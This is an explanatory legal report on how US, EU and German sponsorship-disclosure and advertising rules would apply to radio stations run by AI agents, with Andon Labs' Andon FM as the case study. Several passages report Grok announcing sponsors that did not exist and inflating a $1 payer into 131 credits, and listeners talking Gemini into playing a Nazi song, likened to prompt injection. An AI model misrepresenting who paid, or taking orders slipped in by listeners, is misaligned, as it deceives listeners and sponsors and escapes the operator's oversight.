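# Sponsorship disclosure and advertising law for broadcasters run by AI agents

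## AI agents that run stations, and the law on paid speech

Sponsorship disclosure is a broadcaster's duty to tell its audience when someone has paid for what it airs, and who paid. Radio stations in the United States have had this duty since 1927. For nearly all of that time, people took the money and spoke on air, and lawmakers wrote the rules for people in those jobs. At a few stations, software now does both jobs, looking for sponsors, agreeing on prices, writing the messages and reading them on air.

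The best-documented of these stations make up Andon FM, a project of Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI models real businesses to run and publishes the results. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok an internet station each. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, all four started with the same prompt and a budget of $20, and had to find their own sponsors. The prompt told them to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. Shimabukuro (2026), whose survey of AI radio credits ChatGPT with assistance in its byline, reports that they could buy songs, build a schedule, keep the broadcast queue full, search the web, post on X, email people, handle the station's money and read its audience figures. A telephone line for listeners came later.

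Each model worked as an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose and take its own actions toward a goal. The agent reads the state of the station (the hour, the last song, new messages, the money left), picks an action, carries it out with one of its tools, and uses the result to pick the next one. A sponsor's message gets on air the same way a weather report does, without anyone at Andon Labs having to approve it. The agent decides to include it and writes the text, a speech program turns the text into audio, and the audio joins the stream.

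### What the agents sold

Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment AI Agents Aren't Ready for Radio* (2026) put the four stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars over about six months. Gemini made the only sponsorship deal in that period, selling a startup a month of on-air advertising for $45. For a time, it read the startup's message in every broadcast. Several other deals fell through. Andon Labs partly blamed the simple software it had built around the models, and has since moved the stations to the system that runs its AI-managed shop and café.

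Grok spoke on air of "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors", but no such deals existed. The xAI claim was at least believable, since xAI develops Grok. The Decoder writes that the model "hallucinated" the deals, while a commenter on Hacker News' *We let AIs run radio stations* wrote that Grok "lies" about its crypto funding. The difference matters because some of the rules depend on what a speaker knew. That is hard to judge for Grok, which could not keep its working notes apart from its speech. Scraps of mathematical typesetting code went out on air, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post".

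Andon Labs publicised the stations on 14 May 2026, and thousands of people tuned in, some of them to see what they could make the presenters do. After that, a listener paid Grok one dollar, and Grok treated the payer as a major sponsor and named it 131 times. The count is Andon Labs' own, from its 7 July follow-up, *Andon FM, Six Weeks Later*, as Shimabukuro summarises it.

These episodes pose different legal problems. A hidden sponsor is one that pays a station without the audience learning of the payment. An invented sponsor is one that a station announces despite having no commercial relationship with it. Grok's xAI and crypto sponsors were invented. The startup that paid Gemini $45 was real, and would count as hidden only if the message left listeners unaware that anyone had paid for it. The $1 payer was neither hidden nor invented, because the payment was real and Grok named the payer,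 but Grok misrepresented the size of the sponsorship.

Listeners could not have told these cases apart by ear. Frequency is a poor clue to payment on such a station. Gemini's catchphrase "Stay in the manifest", which nobody paid for, rose from 80 uses a day to 229 and appeared in 99 percent of its broadcasts for 84 consecutive days. A plug could also come from a listener rather than from a sponsor or the model itself. Listeners coaxed Gemini into switching languages and once into playing a Nazi marching song, for which it then apologised. Shimabukuro compares this to prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to an AI model inside ordinary input. Someone who can talk an agent into playing a song can presumably talk it into praising a product without anyone paying for it.

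With an audience came money. Shimabukuro gives these figures from the July follow-up, counted from the public launch:

| Station | Model | Listening hours | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| OpenAIR | GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

That comes to about $5,700, or 21 cents for each hour that somebody listened. The total does not separate sponsorship from other income. The agents mostly spent what they earned on more songs. These sums are tiny by the standards of commercial radio, and a regulator would consider that when setting priorities. But a dollar was enough to produce 131 on-air credits, so revenue is a poor measure of how much misleading speech was broadcast.

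### Degrees of automation

Most of what is called AI radio does not have an agent running the station. Stations have used automation for decades to play songs and commercials from a log that someone prepared in advance. HIPTHER.FM, an internet station for the gaming and technology industries that launched on 28 July 2026, works in a similar way. Its system turns headlines from news feeds into scripts, and a synthetic voice reads them every hour from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. AI writes the words, but the timetable and the choice of feeds are fixed, and the published description does not mention the software negotiating with advertisers.

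At a station with an AI host, people still make the decisions. Radio Tel Aviv's Odelia AI presents a two-hour weekday programme in a prime slot. Gemini drafts the script, a person reviews and edits it, and a voice generator then speaks it. Odelia's creators describe it as Israel's first autonomous radio host, which overstates its autonomy. In Los Angeles, Entravision pairs an AI personality named Coyotec with a human host, GeeGee Guzman, on José 97.5. Entravision says the show is gaining Hispanic male listeners (Coats, 2026, *Entravision Says Its AI On-Air Experiment Is Working in LA*).

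Andon FM's four outlets are AI-run stations, where an AI agent makes both the programming and the business decisions. The on-air voice has little to do with this distinction. Disclosure depends on who knows about a payment. With a pre-set log, a salesperson knows who bought the spot. With Odelia, an editor sees the script before it airs and can ask why a restaurant is in it. On Grok's station, Grok was the only party certain to know about the payment when it mattered.

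The categories will probably blur. ENCO, which makes automation software for broadcasters, released a product in 2026 that can automatically generate sponsored audio for both over-the-air stations and streams. A conventional station could use AI to produce its advertising copy long before it let an AI agent run its business.

The operator of an AI-run station is the person or company that puts the agent in charge and can stop it. Andon FM's operator is Andon Labs, which put a newer model in charge of Claude's station in April 2026, did the same with Grok's in May, and later paused Grok's station because the output had become so bad. Being an operator in this sense does not settle whether the person or company is legally liable, or whether it is also a licensee, the holder of a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator. José 97.5 broadcasts under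 an FCC licence, while Andon FM does not need one because it streams over the internet.

### Why stations have to name their payers

The American rule goes back to the Radio Act of 1927, which required stations to announce when they had been paid to broadcast something. The requirement applied only to stations. By the 1950s record companies had realised they could pay the disc jockey instead, since he chose the records and could hide the payment from his employer. The trade called this payola, meaning payment for airplay or other programme content that nobody reports to the station or announces to the audience.

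In 1959 a US House subcommittee investigating rigged television quiz shows turned to payola, payments to disc jockeys for playing records. Alan Freed, a disc jockey who helped popularise the phrase "rock and roll", lost his job at WABC in New York that November after refusing to sign a statement that he had never taken payola. He later pleaded guilty to commercial bribery, a state offence. At the time, no federal law made it a crime for a disc jockey to conceal such payments.

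In 1960, Congress amended the Communications Act to require people who pay for airplay, and station employees who accept the payment, to report it to the station before the broadcast. The amendments also required the station to make reasonable efforts to learn of such payments so that it could tell the audience. The duty to announce that material was paid for, and by whom, is called sponsorship identification. Paying for airplay is still legal, but it becomes illegal payola when it goes unreported (The Washington Times, 2025).

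Under the 1960 scheme, the payer and the disc jockey tell the station about a payment, and the station tells the listener. The scheme assumes that the disc jockey and the station are different parties, one of whom might deceive the other. On an AI-run station, the same agent takes the payment, keeps the accounts and reads out the sponsorship credit. It has no management to report to unless the operator has arranged for someone to check.

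Payola has not gone away on ordinary radio either. On 9 July 2026 the FCC (2026) announced an agreement with iHeartMedia, the largest owner of radio stations in the United States, after investigating what the industry calls "showola", in which a station presses artists to play its concerts free or cheaply in return for airplay. The FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026) describes the allegation that artists got extra airplay for performing at company events and that listeners were not told. Oxenford (2026), in *FCC Consent Decree with iHeart Discusses How Exchanging Airplay for Discounts*, points out that iHeart admitted no violation and that the agency identified no specific conduct as one. The case still shows that regulators read "consideration" broadly enough that a free concert can count. The term means money, services or anything else of value that someone gives or promises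 in return for something.

### What the FCC, the FTC and EU law protect

The FCC gives several reasons for its rules, and not all of them carry over to an AI-run stream. Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Settles with iHeart Over Payola Charges* quotes the agency on the need for consumers to "know who is attempting to persuade them". In approving that settlement, the FCC also spoke of protecting honest broadcasters and sponsors from competitors who conceal their deals, and it presented the settlement as a fair deal for artists. JD Supra's *FCC Enforcement Advisory Issued Regarding Payola and the Sponsorship Identification Requirements* reports that a February 2025 advisory added localism, the principle that a station should serve its own community. In the agency's view, payola conflicts with localism when financial interest decides what goes on air. Listeners to Thinking Frequencies have as much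 interest in knowing who is persuading them as listeners to José 97.5, but localism is harder to apply to a stream that has no particular town as its audience.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers' choices, whether or not a broadcasting licence is involved. Its central concept is deception, which means a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. Two further concepts apply to advertising. An endorsement is an advertising message that the audience is likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A material connection is a tie between endorser and advertiser that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Gomez (2026), in *Was your favorite music influencer paid to post that song?*, describes social media influencers who take money to promote songs without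 disclosing it, and compares them to the radio hosts of an earlier era.

Deception can occur without a hidden payment. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay nearly $1 million in total. According to Radio & Television Business Report's *FTC, CMG Settle ‘Active Listening’ Customer Dupe Claims* (2026), the firms had allegedly sold their advertising customers a nonexistent AI service for targeting local advertisements using conversations overheard by people's smart devices. An AI agent could similarly mislead a prospective sponsor by exaggerating what its station offers, whatever it tells its listeners.

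European Union law has no single counterpart to the American sponsorship rule. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive covers television and video services and leaves radio largely to national law. It requires that audiences be able to recognise commercial communications, the EU term for content that promotes goods, services or a business, including advertising, sponsorship and product placement. To keep sponsors from influencing programmes, it also places duties on whoever has editorial responsibility, meaning effective control over which programmes are chosen and how they are arranged. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers' economic decisions in any medium, including radio.

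The transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, are meant to let people know when they are dealing with a machine or hearing something a machine made. The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A station could meet the transparency obligations in full, with a clear notice that its host is an AI, without telling listeners who paid for a song to be played.

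## Which broadcasts and streams the rules reach

Whether listeners have a right to know who paid for a programme depends partly on how the programme reaches them. Suppose an AI agent produces an hour of music and talk, and a meal-kit company pays it $45 to praise the company's boxes between songs. The agent's operator could put that hour on a licensed FM station, a live web stream, a podcast feed or an online video channel, or send it to a transmitter across the border. Quite different laws would apply to the same programme depending on the route. In this section, the operator is a private company, American in discussions of US law and German in discussions of EU law.

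### Licensed stations and the FCC

Section 317 of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, requires an announcement for paid matter "broadcast by any radio station". The term "radio station" includes television stations, because the Act defines radio communication to cover pictures as well as sounds, but it does not include internet radio stations.

Andon FM has no duty under section 317 because internet streaming is not broadcasting under the Act. The Act defines broadcasting as sending out radio communications for the public to receive, directly or through relay stations. An FM transmitter radiates one signal that any receiver in range can pick up, while a web server sends a separate copy of the audio to each listener who requests it. Even when the audio reaches the listener over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, the radio link is delivering data to one customer.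 On a page archived in 2013, the FCC told would-be webcasters that it does not regulate internet-only stations and that they need no authorisation to start one. The page is old, but the statutory definitions behind it still apply.

Only a person or company can hold a broadcast licence. An applicant needs a construction permit before building a station, and section 319 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code lets the FCC ask about the applicant's citizenship, character, finances and technical ability. An AI agent could fill in the form but could not be the applicant. Once the station is running, it hardly matters to the FCC who is at the microphone. The FCC explained on another archived page that disc jockeys no longer need an operator's licence. The licensee remains responsible for the station, so if the owner of José 97.5 handed the whole station to an AI agent, section 317 would still apply.

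Now suppose a local FM station starts relaying Claude's station, Thinking Frequencies, overnight. The stream itself stays outside the FCC's rules, but the relay is a broadcast. There is a complication, because section 317 covers payments to "the station so broadcasting", and the meal-kit company paid someone else. Other provisions deal with this:

- The FM licensee's duty to ask about payments extends beyond its employees to anyone it deals with directly over programme matter. That would include Andon Labs.
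- Section 508, which the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of payments to individuals connected with broadcasts* sets out, extends the reporting duty to people who produce or supply programmes intended for broadcast. Once they report a payment, the station must announce it.

Andon Labs could therefore acquire a reporting duty just by agreeing to the relay. If the FM station took the stream without asking, the duty would be less clear, since Andon Labs would not have intended its programme for broadcast or dealt with the licensee. Section 325 forbids a broadcasting station to rebroadcast another broadcasting station's programmes without consent, but a web stream is not a broadcasting station, so Andon Labs would have to rely on copyright or contract law.

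Far more often, an FM station streams its own signal, and the stream carries the station's sponsorship announcements. Some stations replace the commercials in the online version. Section 317 does not cover the replacements because they never go out over the air.

Cable has a separate FCC sponsorship rule, which covers "origination cablecasting", meaning programming on channels under the cable operator's exclusive control. The rule would apply to a cable company that gave an AI agent a channel to fill, but not to someone who put the same programme on a YouTube channel.

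In the early 1930s John R. Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who had lost his American broadcasting licence, reached American listeners from a powerful transmitter just inside Mexico. Congress could not license Mexican stations, so it regulated the American end. Under section 325(c), anyone who uses a studio or apparatus in the United States to feed a foreign station that Americans can consistently receive needs an FCC permit. A server in California sending an AI agent's programme to a Mexican transmitter looks like a modern version of Brinkley's studio. But the provision refers to converting or reproducing sound waves, and a speech program starts from text, so one could argue that it doesn't cover the agent's talk, though it would still cover any records the agent plays. A Mexican station that makes its programmes in Mexico has no duty under section 317, even if listeners in Texas can hear it clearly.

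### The FTC and commerce in any medium

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", whatever the medium. A company that sells airtime and promotes its customer's product to listeners across the country is engaged in commerce, even at $45. The FTC therefore has authority over the meal-kit plug on FM, on the web, in a podcast and on video. On FM, the FCC has authority over it too.

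The limits on the FTC's general authority depend mostly on who is acting. That authority does not cover banks, federal credit unions, airlines, or common carriers such as telephone companies when they act as carriers. Broadcasters cannot use the carrier exception because, under the Communications Act, broadcasting does not make a company a common carrier. The exclusions may matter more for sponsors. If a bank had bought the plug, the FTC could pursue the station's operator but would have to leave the bank to its own regulators.

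The FTC's authority over corporations also covers only those that do business for their own profit or that of their members. Andon Labs is a company whose agents had instructions to turn a profit. A nonprofit university laboratory that repeated the experiment might be outside the FTC's authority, even if its agent read out the same advertisements.

The FTC can act against a station abroad if the practice causes or is likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, or if important conduct takes place there. It could probably act against a Mexican station selling to Texans, but probably not against an Estonian web stream that a few Americans happened to find.

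### Pictures and sound in European law

The main distinction in EU law is between video and audio-only programmes. The European Parliament and Council's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) defines a programme as a set of "moving images with or without sound". It covers silent films but not radio, according to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The directive therefore does not apply to the agent's hour on FM, on a live audio stream or in a podcast.

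The video version could be covered. Live webcasting counts as television, and a channel on a video-sharing platform can be a media service in its own right. To meet the definition, the channel must be an economic activity whose principal purpose is to provide programmes to the general public, to inform, entertain or educate, and someone must have editorial responsibility for it.

Many music streams on video platforms show only a still cover, which is not a moving image. An animated host reading the news is clearly a moving image. A pulsing waveform is harder to classify, and the nearest guidance is a recital that treats animated graphics on websites as incidental.

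Audience size also matters because the directive is meant for mass media that could have a clear impact on a significant share of the public. Even Thinking Frequencies, the most popular Andon station, averaged only about nine listeners at a time in roughly the eight weeks after the public launch. The recital refers to intended and potential impact, so a small channel open to everyone is not automatically exempt, but a regulator could reasonably look at larger channels first.

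The provider must also come under a member state's jurisdiction, usually by being established there. A video channel run from San Francisco would not, even if Europeans could watch it, unless it used a satellite up-link in a member state or that state's satellite capacity.

Audio falls largely under national media law. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the country's sixteen states, defines broadcasting as a scheduled, linear service offering journalistic and editorial content in moving images *or sound* for the public to receive simultaneously. That wording can cover live web radio as well as FM, whereas American law groups live web radio with podcasts. Private broadcasters in Germany generally need a licence, but not if their programme has little significance for public opinion or averages fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months. A German version of Andon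 FM could start without a licence but would still have to follow the treaty's advertising rules. Podcasts belong to a separate category, "telemedia", which has its own advertising rules.

Several EU laws also cover sound, each for its own purposes:

- **The e-Commerce Directive** covers services supplied electronically, at a distance and at the recipient's individual request, normally for remuneration, which can come from advertisers. A podcast fits. A live stream probably does not, because everyone hears the same thing at the same time, and EU law treats radio broadcasting as a service that nobody requests individually. The provider must have its establishment in the EU.
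- **The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive**, whose approach a legislative memorandum reproduced by EU Monitor describes as "cross-media", can cover all five versions of the programme, including the foreign broadcast if the seller is targeting consumers in the EU. A sponsor misled about the size of the audience would need other law, because a business is not a consumer.
- **The European Parliament and Council's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024)** defines programmes as moving images "or sounds" and expressly includes radio and audio podcasts. It excludes corporate communication and most user uploads. One could argue that Andon FM is publicity for Andon Labs, but its stations also entertain the public and sell airtime to others. The Act imposes no general duty to announce sponsors. Its provisions on services from outside the EU concern threats to public security, such as incitement to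 terrorism.

The audiovisual directive excludes radio, but that may change. The European Commission is reviewing the directive in 2026. In July the European Media Board, which brings together national media regulators, recommended covering podcasts and radio "in a targeted way", subject to an impact assessment (*The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD*, 2026).

Haug (2026), in *EU-forslag*, reports that a separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, aims among other things to make influencers label advertising more clearly. Voxeurop's *Influencers or journalists?* criticises the proposal for defining an influencer only as someone who sells. A synthetic host that sells meal kits would raise the question of whether an influencer must be a person under that definition.

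### The same programme by five routes

The table assumes a for-profit operator and an actual payment for the promotion. The last column uses Germany as the example of national law. "Consumer law" there means the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the national rules that implement it.

| Route | FCC sponsorship rules | FTC Act | EU audiovisual directive | Other law in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
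| Licensed FM | Yes | Yes | No, audio only | Media treaty, consumer law, Media Freedom Act |
| Live web stream | No, unless a licensed station relays it | Yes | No, audio only | Media treaty, often without a licence; consumer law, Media Freedom Act |
| Podcast | No | Yes | No, audio only | Media treaty as telemedia; e-Commerce Directive, consumer law, Media Freedom Act |
| Online video channel | No | Yes | Probably, if someone has editorial responsibility | Media treaty, consumer law, Media Freedom Act; e-Commerce Directive if on demand |
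| Radio station abroad, heard locally | No sponsorship duty; permit needed if a US studio feeds it | Yes, if US injury is foreseeable or important conduct occurs there | No, audio only | Mainly the station's home law; consumer law if it targets buyers in Germany |

### Editorial responsibility without an editor

The condition in the video row, editorial responsibility, could decide whether the directive covers a channel run by an AI agent. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Editorial Responsibility* calls the notion "decisive" for determining which services are covered. Whoever has that effective control over the programmes must be a "natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an entity such as a company. Since an AI agent is neither, if the operator does not have editorial responsibility, nobody does, and the directive's rules for media services do not apply to the channel.

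There is a reasonable argument that nobody has editorial responsibility for Andon FM. The definition requires the *exercise* of control, and the directive describes editorial decisions as those taken regularly and linked to the service's day-to-day operation. On Andon FM, the agents make those decisions. Andon Labs set the agents up, can remove them and has occasionally stepped in, but none of that amounts to choosing a programme. The directive also accepts that a company can organise content by algorithm without having editorial responsibility for it, as video-sharing platforms do.

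The comparison with platforms is weaker than it looks, because a platform's users make and upload the videos. The directive also excludes companies that only transmit programmes for which third parties have editorial responsibility, but an AI-run station has no such third party. Its operator chose the agent, gave it a purpose, tools and a budget, and can overrule it at any time. Television companies also delegate programming decisions, and a company is still clearly the provider when its board doesn't choose each film.

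If a company were not responsible for its software's choices, it could escape the sponsorship rules by dismissing its last editor, which would be an odd result. A sceptic could object that the law attributes an employee's choices to the employer but has no equally settled rule for software.

Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act gives media providers some protection when very large online platforms restrict their content. To qualify, a provider must declare, among other things, that it is a media service provider and that it does not publish AI-generated content without "human review or editorial control". Listing these as separate items suggests that an outlet can be a provider and still fail the AI condition, although the wording of that condition could also be read to imply that unreviewed AI output lacks editorial control altogether.

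On balance, the operator's control should be enough to give it editorial responsibility, at least where it supervises the agent as Andon Labs has. This is harder to argue for someone who starts an agent and leaves it unsupervised, although regulators would least want to exempt that operator. Member states may specify what "effective control" means, so they could reach different answers. German courts would face a similar question about audio, because the media treaty's definition of broadcasting requires journalistic and editorial content. The directive leaves it to national law whether an operator with editorial responsibility is liable.

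The answer also affects which country has jurisdiction. An operator might have its head office in Berlin and run its model in a Virginia data centre. If the agent's choices count as editorial decisions taken in Virginia, Germany has jurisdiction under the usual test only if a significant part of the programme workforce is in Germany, and this station has no workforce. A regulator would then have to apply the satellite criteria, followed by the EU treaties' general rules on establishment, which would probably give Germany jurisdiction anyway. If the people who instruct and supervise the agent from the Berlin office make the editorial decisions, Germany has jurisdiction at the first step.

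## Payment for airtime under US broadcasting law

Andon FM's agents work outside US broadcasting law because their stations only stream. The law would apply if the owner of an ordinary FM station gave an agent the same job. The agent would pick the music, sell the airtime and speak on air under the owner's licence.

The station would come under section 317, on announcing paid matter, and section 508, on reporting payments. FCC documents cite section 508 as section 507, its number in the Communications Act. Most of the details and exceptions are in rule 73.1212, the FCC's *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements*.

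### What counts as payment

Section 317, reproduced on FindLaw, covers anything a station broadcasts in return for "money, service or other valuable consideration". It sets no minimum, so Gemini's $45 would be enough. It also covers payment that has been promised or charged but not yet received. An agent that bills a startup and begins reading its message the same afternoon must therefore announce the sponsorship that afternoon, even if the startup never pays.

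The payment must be for the broadcast matter. If a listener sends a dollar because she likes the music and the agent then decides to thank her by name, the thanks are probably a courtesy. If the agent had told listeners that a dollar buys a mention, the listener would be a sponsor. Section 317 does not require an announcement where nobody has paid or promised anything, as with Grok's invented crypto sponsors.

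Consideration can also reach the station "indirectly". Without that word, a record label could pay a consultancy belonging to the station's owner, or cover the owner's cloud-computing bill, and argue that the station itself had received nothing. The computing bill is a realistic example for an AI-run station, because the company that pays to run the model may not be the one that holds the licence.

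### Things supplied free or cheaply

Stations routinely receive free material, and announcing every promotional record would be tiresome. Under a proviso in section 317, a service or item that someone supplies free or for a nominal charge for use in a broadcast is not consideration unless the supplier gets in return a mention beyond what the use reasonably calls for. The proviso covers services and property but not money. A presenter who plays a free record can name the song and the singer without triggering an announcement. If the label supplied the record on condition that the presenter also urge listeners to buy tickets for the singer's tour, the station has to announce the arrangement.

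A free concert at a station's festival is different because the station wants it mainly to draw a crowd, not to broadcast. In its February 2025 advisory, *Covert Manipulation of Radio Airplay Based on Artist Participation in Promotions*, the FCC told licensees and their staff not to compel or accept unreported free or reduced-fee performances in exchange for better airplay. Artists may still choose to play for free, but trading a performance for airplay without disclosing it is a violation.

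A discount on songs falls somewhere between the free record and the free concert. Suppose a label offers the agent 40 percent off its catalogue in return for more plays. The FCC would probably expect an announcement because the label is buying extra plays, which is the reason it objected to reduced-fee concerts. Read literally, the proviso does not help the station, since 60 percent of the usual price is not a nominal charge. The owner could reply that the label might have given the songs away for broadcast without any announcement, so charging for them should not make one necessary. That is a fair point about the price of the songs, but it does not address the promise of extra plays.

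The station would then have to work out which plays to announce. If the agent played the label's songs ten times a day before the deal and fifteen times afterwards, nobody can say which five the discount bought. The safe course is to announce all fifteen, or to agree with the label on particular slots for the extra plays.

If a record label cuts its prices for everyone, and an AI agent running a station buys and plays more of the label's songs because they are cheaper, the label has not traded the discount for airplay. The iHeartMedia settlement contains a similar distinction. The FCC allowed the company to tell the public that artists may see a "natural increase in airplay" around an event, but an increase that results from an agreement or understanding with the artist or label requires sponsorship identification.

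A label might give an agent an unconditional discount, and the agent might write in its planning notes that it should play the label more often to get a good price next time. The label has asked for nothing, so at that point there is probably no understanding between them. If discounts and plays keep following each other for several months, a regulator could reasonably infer one, even if no email contains an offer. The regulator would have to guess at a human music director's motive. An agent's motive might be recorded in its notes, although a language model's notes are not always a reliable account of why it did something.

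The proviso is also the main issue when a developer lets a station use its AI model free. Suppose the station would otherwise pay $2,000 a month for the model, which acts as presenter and praises its developer on air several times a day. Because the model writes and speaks the programmes, it fits the description of a service for use in connection with a broadcast, though it would fit less well if it were doing the station's accounts. An hourly line naming the model and its developer is reasonably related to the use, but advice to cancel a rival's subscription and buy the developer's is not reasonably related to it.

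Even then, section 317 requires an announcement only if the developer supplied the model *in consideration for* the extra praise. If the contract requires three favourable mentions a day, the station has to announce that the developer supplied the model. But a model may favour its developer because of how the developer trained it, without any agreement with the station. Section 317, as worded, does not require an announcement for that praise.

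The developer made the model that speaks on air, so it arguably gets through design the promotion that a record label would have to buy. That is a good reason to change the rule, but there is still no bargain between the developer and the station. The FCC would have a better case if the developer knew from testing that the model promoted its products, offered the model free to stations for that reason, and found a licensee that accepted it on the same understanding.

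When a programme deals with political matters or controversial issues of public importance, the FCC requires an announcement whenever someone supplies material, including scripts and talent, as an inducement to broadcast it, even if the supplier gets no extra mention in it. If the developer offered its model free to persuade the station to run a series arguing against AI regulation, the station would have to credit the developer at the beginning and end of each episode, or only once if the episode lasts five minutes or less. It would also have to keep a list of the developer's chief executives or directors for the public to inspect.

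### What the station has to announce

In an ordinary sponsorship announcement, the station must state that someone sponsored, paid for or furnished the matter, and who that was. It must do this at the time of the broadcast, so a list of sponsors on its website is not enough.

The announcement must name the real payer. When an intermediary buys the time for someone else, the station must name that other party if it knows who it is or could find out with reasonable diligence. Judge Walker (2022), in *National Association of Broadcasters v. FCC*, recalls the announcement before Ronald Reagan's televised speech for Barry Goldwater in October 1964, which named both the sponsoring group, TV for Goldwater-Miller, and the candidate it supported. Advertisers may soon use AI agents to buy airtime from stations' agents. If a meal-kit company's software makes the purchase, the announcement must name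 the company.

The disclosure rule is less strict for advertisements for commercial products or services. The advertisement has to mention the sponsor's name or the product's name only once, at any point, as long as it is clear that the mention identifies the sponsor. A car dealer's commercial therefore does not have to include the words "paid for by".

Gemini's $45 deal would normally qualify if Gemini read the message as an advertisement. It could pause the music to describe the startup's product and give the web address, without saying "sponsored". The clarity condition might still be a problem. Conventional stations often mark commercials with a break, a jingle or a different voice. When the same synthetic voice reads the news, introduces the songs and advertises the startup, the agent needs another way to make the change obvious.

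Now suppose that Gemini promotes the startup while chatting between songs. It tells listeners that the startup's app has made its week much easier and mentions the name twice. Listeners have no particular reason to think that anyone paid for this. Gemini would have to state that the startup paid for the mention. A single statement on the first day would not cover the whole month, because the announcement has to accompany the paid matter.

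The closest precedent is a 2012 case about WLS, a Chicago news and talk station, described in the law firm Wiley Rein's *Simply Naming a Sponsor Not Enough for Broadcasters to Comply* (2012). An organisation called Workers Independent News had bought several programmes and 72 short spots. Most of the spots made their sponsorship clear, but eleven 90-second ones did not. These named the organisation and the presenter at the start and end, but the rest could pass for a news report on the Chicago economy, with clips of a state representative and a state official. The FCC proposed a $44,000 fine.

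The FCC rejected WLS's argument that listeners could not have been confused because the spots ran among other commercial matter. Gemini's owner could not make even that argument, since Gemini's chat runs among the songs. However, WLS could not use the commercial exception because its spots did not advertise a commercial product or service. The startup's app is a commercial product, so Gemini's owner could still argue that the name alone was clear enough. With no break in the conversation and no sales pitch, that argument would be weak.

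The FCC waives the sponsorship announcement for classified advertisements by individuals, but not by businesses. If a listener paid an agent a dollar to say that she was selling a guitar, the station would not have to air a sponsorship credit, but it would have to keep her name and address on a list for two years.

### Reporting payments up the chain

A station can only announce payments that it knows about, and many happen before a programme reaches it. Section 508, also available from FindLaw, requires people along the production chain to pass the information on. Suppose a label pays a freelance producer $500 to include a song in a countdown show that a distributor supplies to FM stations:

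1. The label and the producer each have to disclose the payment before the broadcast. They can tell the producer's employer, the party for whom the producer is making the show, or the station's licensee.
2. The distributor has to tell whoever receives the show from it about any payment it knows of or has heard about from others.
3. Once the report reaches the station, section 317 requires the station to make the announcement.

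An announcement already in the programme counts as the report, so the producer does not need to make a separate one. Failing to report is a crime for station employees, those who pay them, and outside producers, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Most of the reporting duties still apply when an AI agent replaces the producer. The label is still a person that made a payment, so it still has to report. The agent has no such duty, because the Communications Act's definition of a person lists individuals, partnerships, associations, joint-stock companies, trusts and corporations, and software does not resemble any of them. If the money goes into the account of the company that operates the agent, that company has arguably accepted the payment and has to report it. The company's duty as a supplier to pass on information depends on what it knows, which is less clear when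 only its software has read the email.

An honest label might assume that it has told the station about the payment because it agreed everything with the agent by email. That would be a mistake if the agent works for an outside producer, because the label would have told only the party that took the payment. The label would be wise to write to a person at the licensee as well.

When the agent works for the station itself, the money goes to the station rather than to an employee. Section 317 therefore directly requires the station to announce the payment, and no report is needed.

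### Whom the licensee has to ask

Section 317(c) requires a licensee to use "reasonable diligence" to get the information it needs from its employees and from other persons it deals with directly over programme matter. The FCC tried to extend this duty in 2021, after reports that the Chinese and Russian governments were secretly leasing time on American stations. Before leasing airtime, a station had to tell the customer about the disclosure rules, ask whether the customer was a foreign governmental entity or an agent of one, and ask the same about anyone further back in the chain. It also had to check the customer's name against two federal sources and keep a record of these steps.

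The National Association of Broadcasters successfully challenged the FCC's requirement that broadcasters check federal sources. Walker, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the statute imposes "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", so a broadcaster has to be diligent in asking its employees and sponsors, and "nothing more". The court reasoned that Congress had chosen whom broadcasters must ask and that the FCC could not add to the list, even though an identification that may be false is of little use to listeners. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, criticised the decision for its "inflexible adherence to statutory text" and its unfamiliarity with the history of the provisions.

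An AI agent is not among the sources listed in section 317(c), because it is neither an employee in any ordinary sense nor a person with whom the licensee deals. On a strict reading of the 2022 decision, the FCC could not require a licensee to search its agent's records, just as it could not require a search of a federal website. The licensee would then have no duty under section 317(c) to consult those records, even though they were the one source certain to contain the deal.

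This gap is smaller than it looks. A sponsor that negotiated with the station's agent by email and paid the station's account has dealt directly with the station, so the licensee still has to ask the sponsor. The licensee also has to ask any outside company that supplies programmes made by the agent. More importantly, the diligence provision exists to help the station learn what it needs for the announcement, and does not excuse it from announcing money it accepted itself. An owner would have little excuse for not knowing why $45 had arrived in the station's account, but could be honestly unaware that the agent had promised airplay in return for some less visible favour.

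In its 2025 advisory, the FCC expected more diligence from stations whose format or circumstances make them susceptible to payola, such as a station that reports its plays to the record charts, than from one that broadcasts only news. A susceptible station may fall short of reasonable diligence if it only has employees sign affidavits promising not to break the payola laws. A station where the same software chooses the records and sells the airtime seems at least as susceptible as one that reports to the charts.

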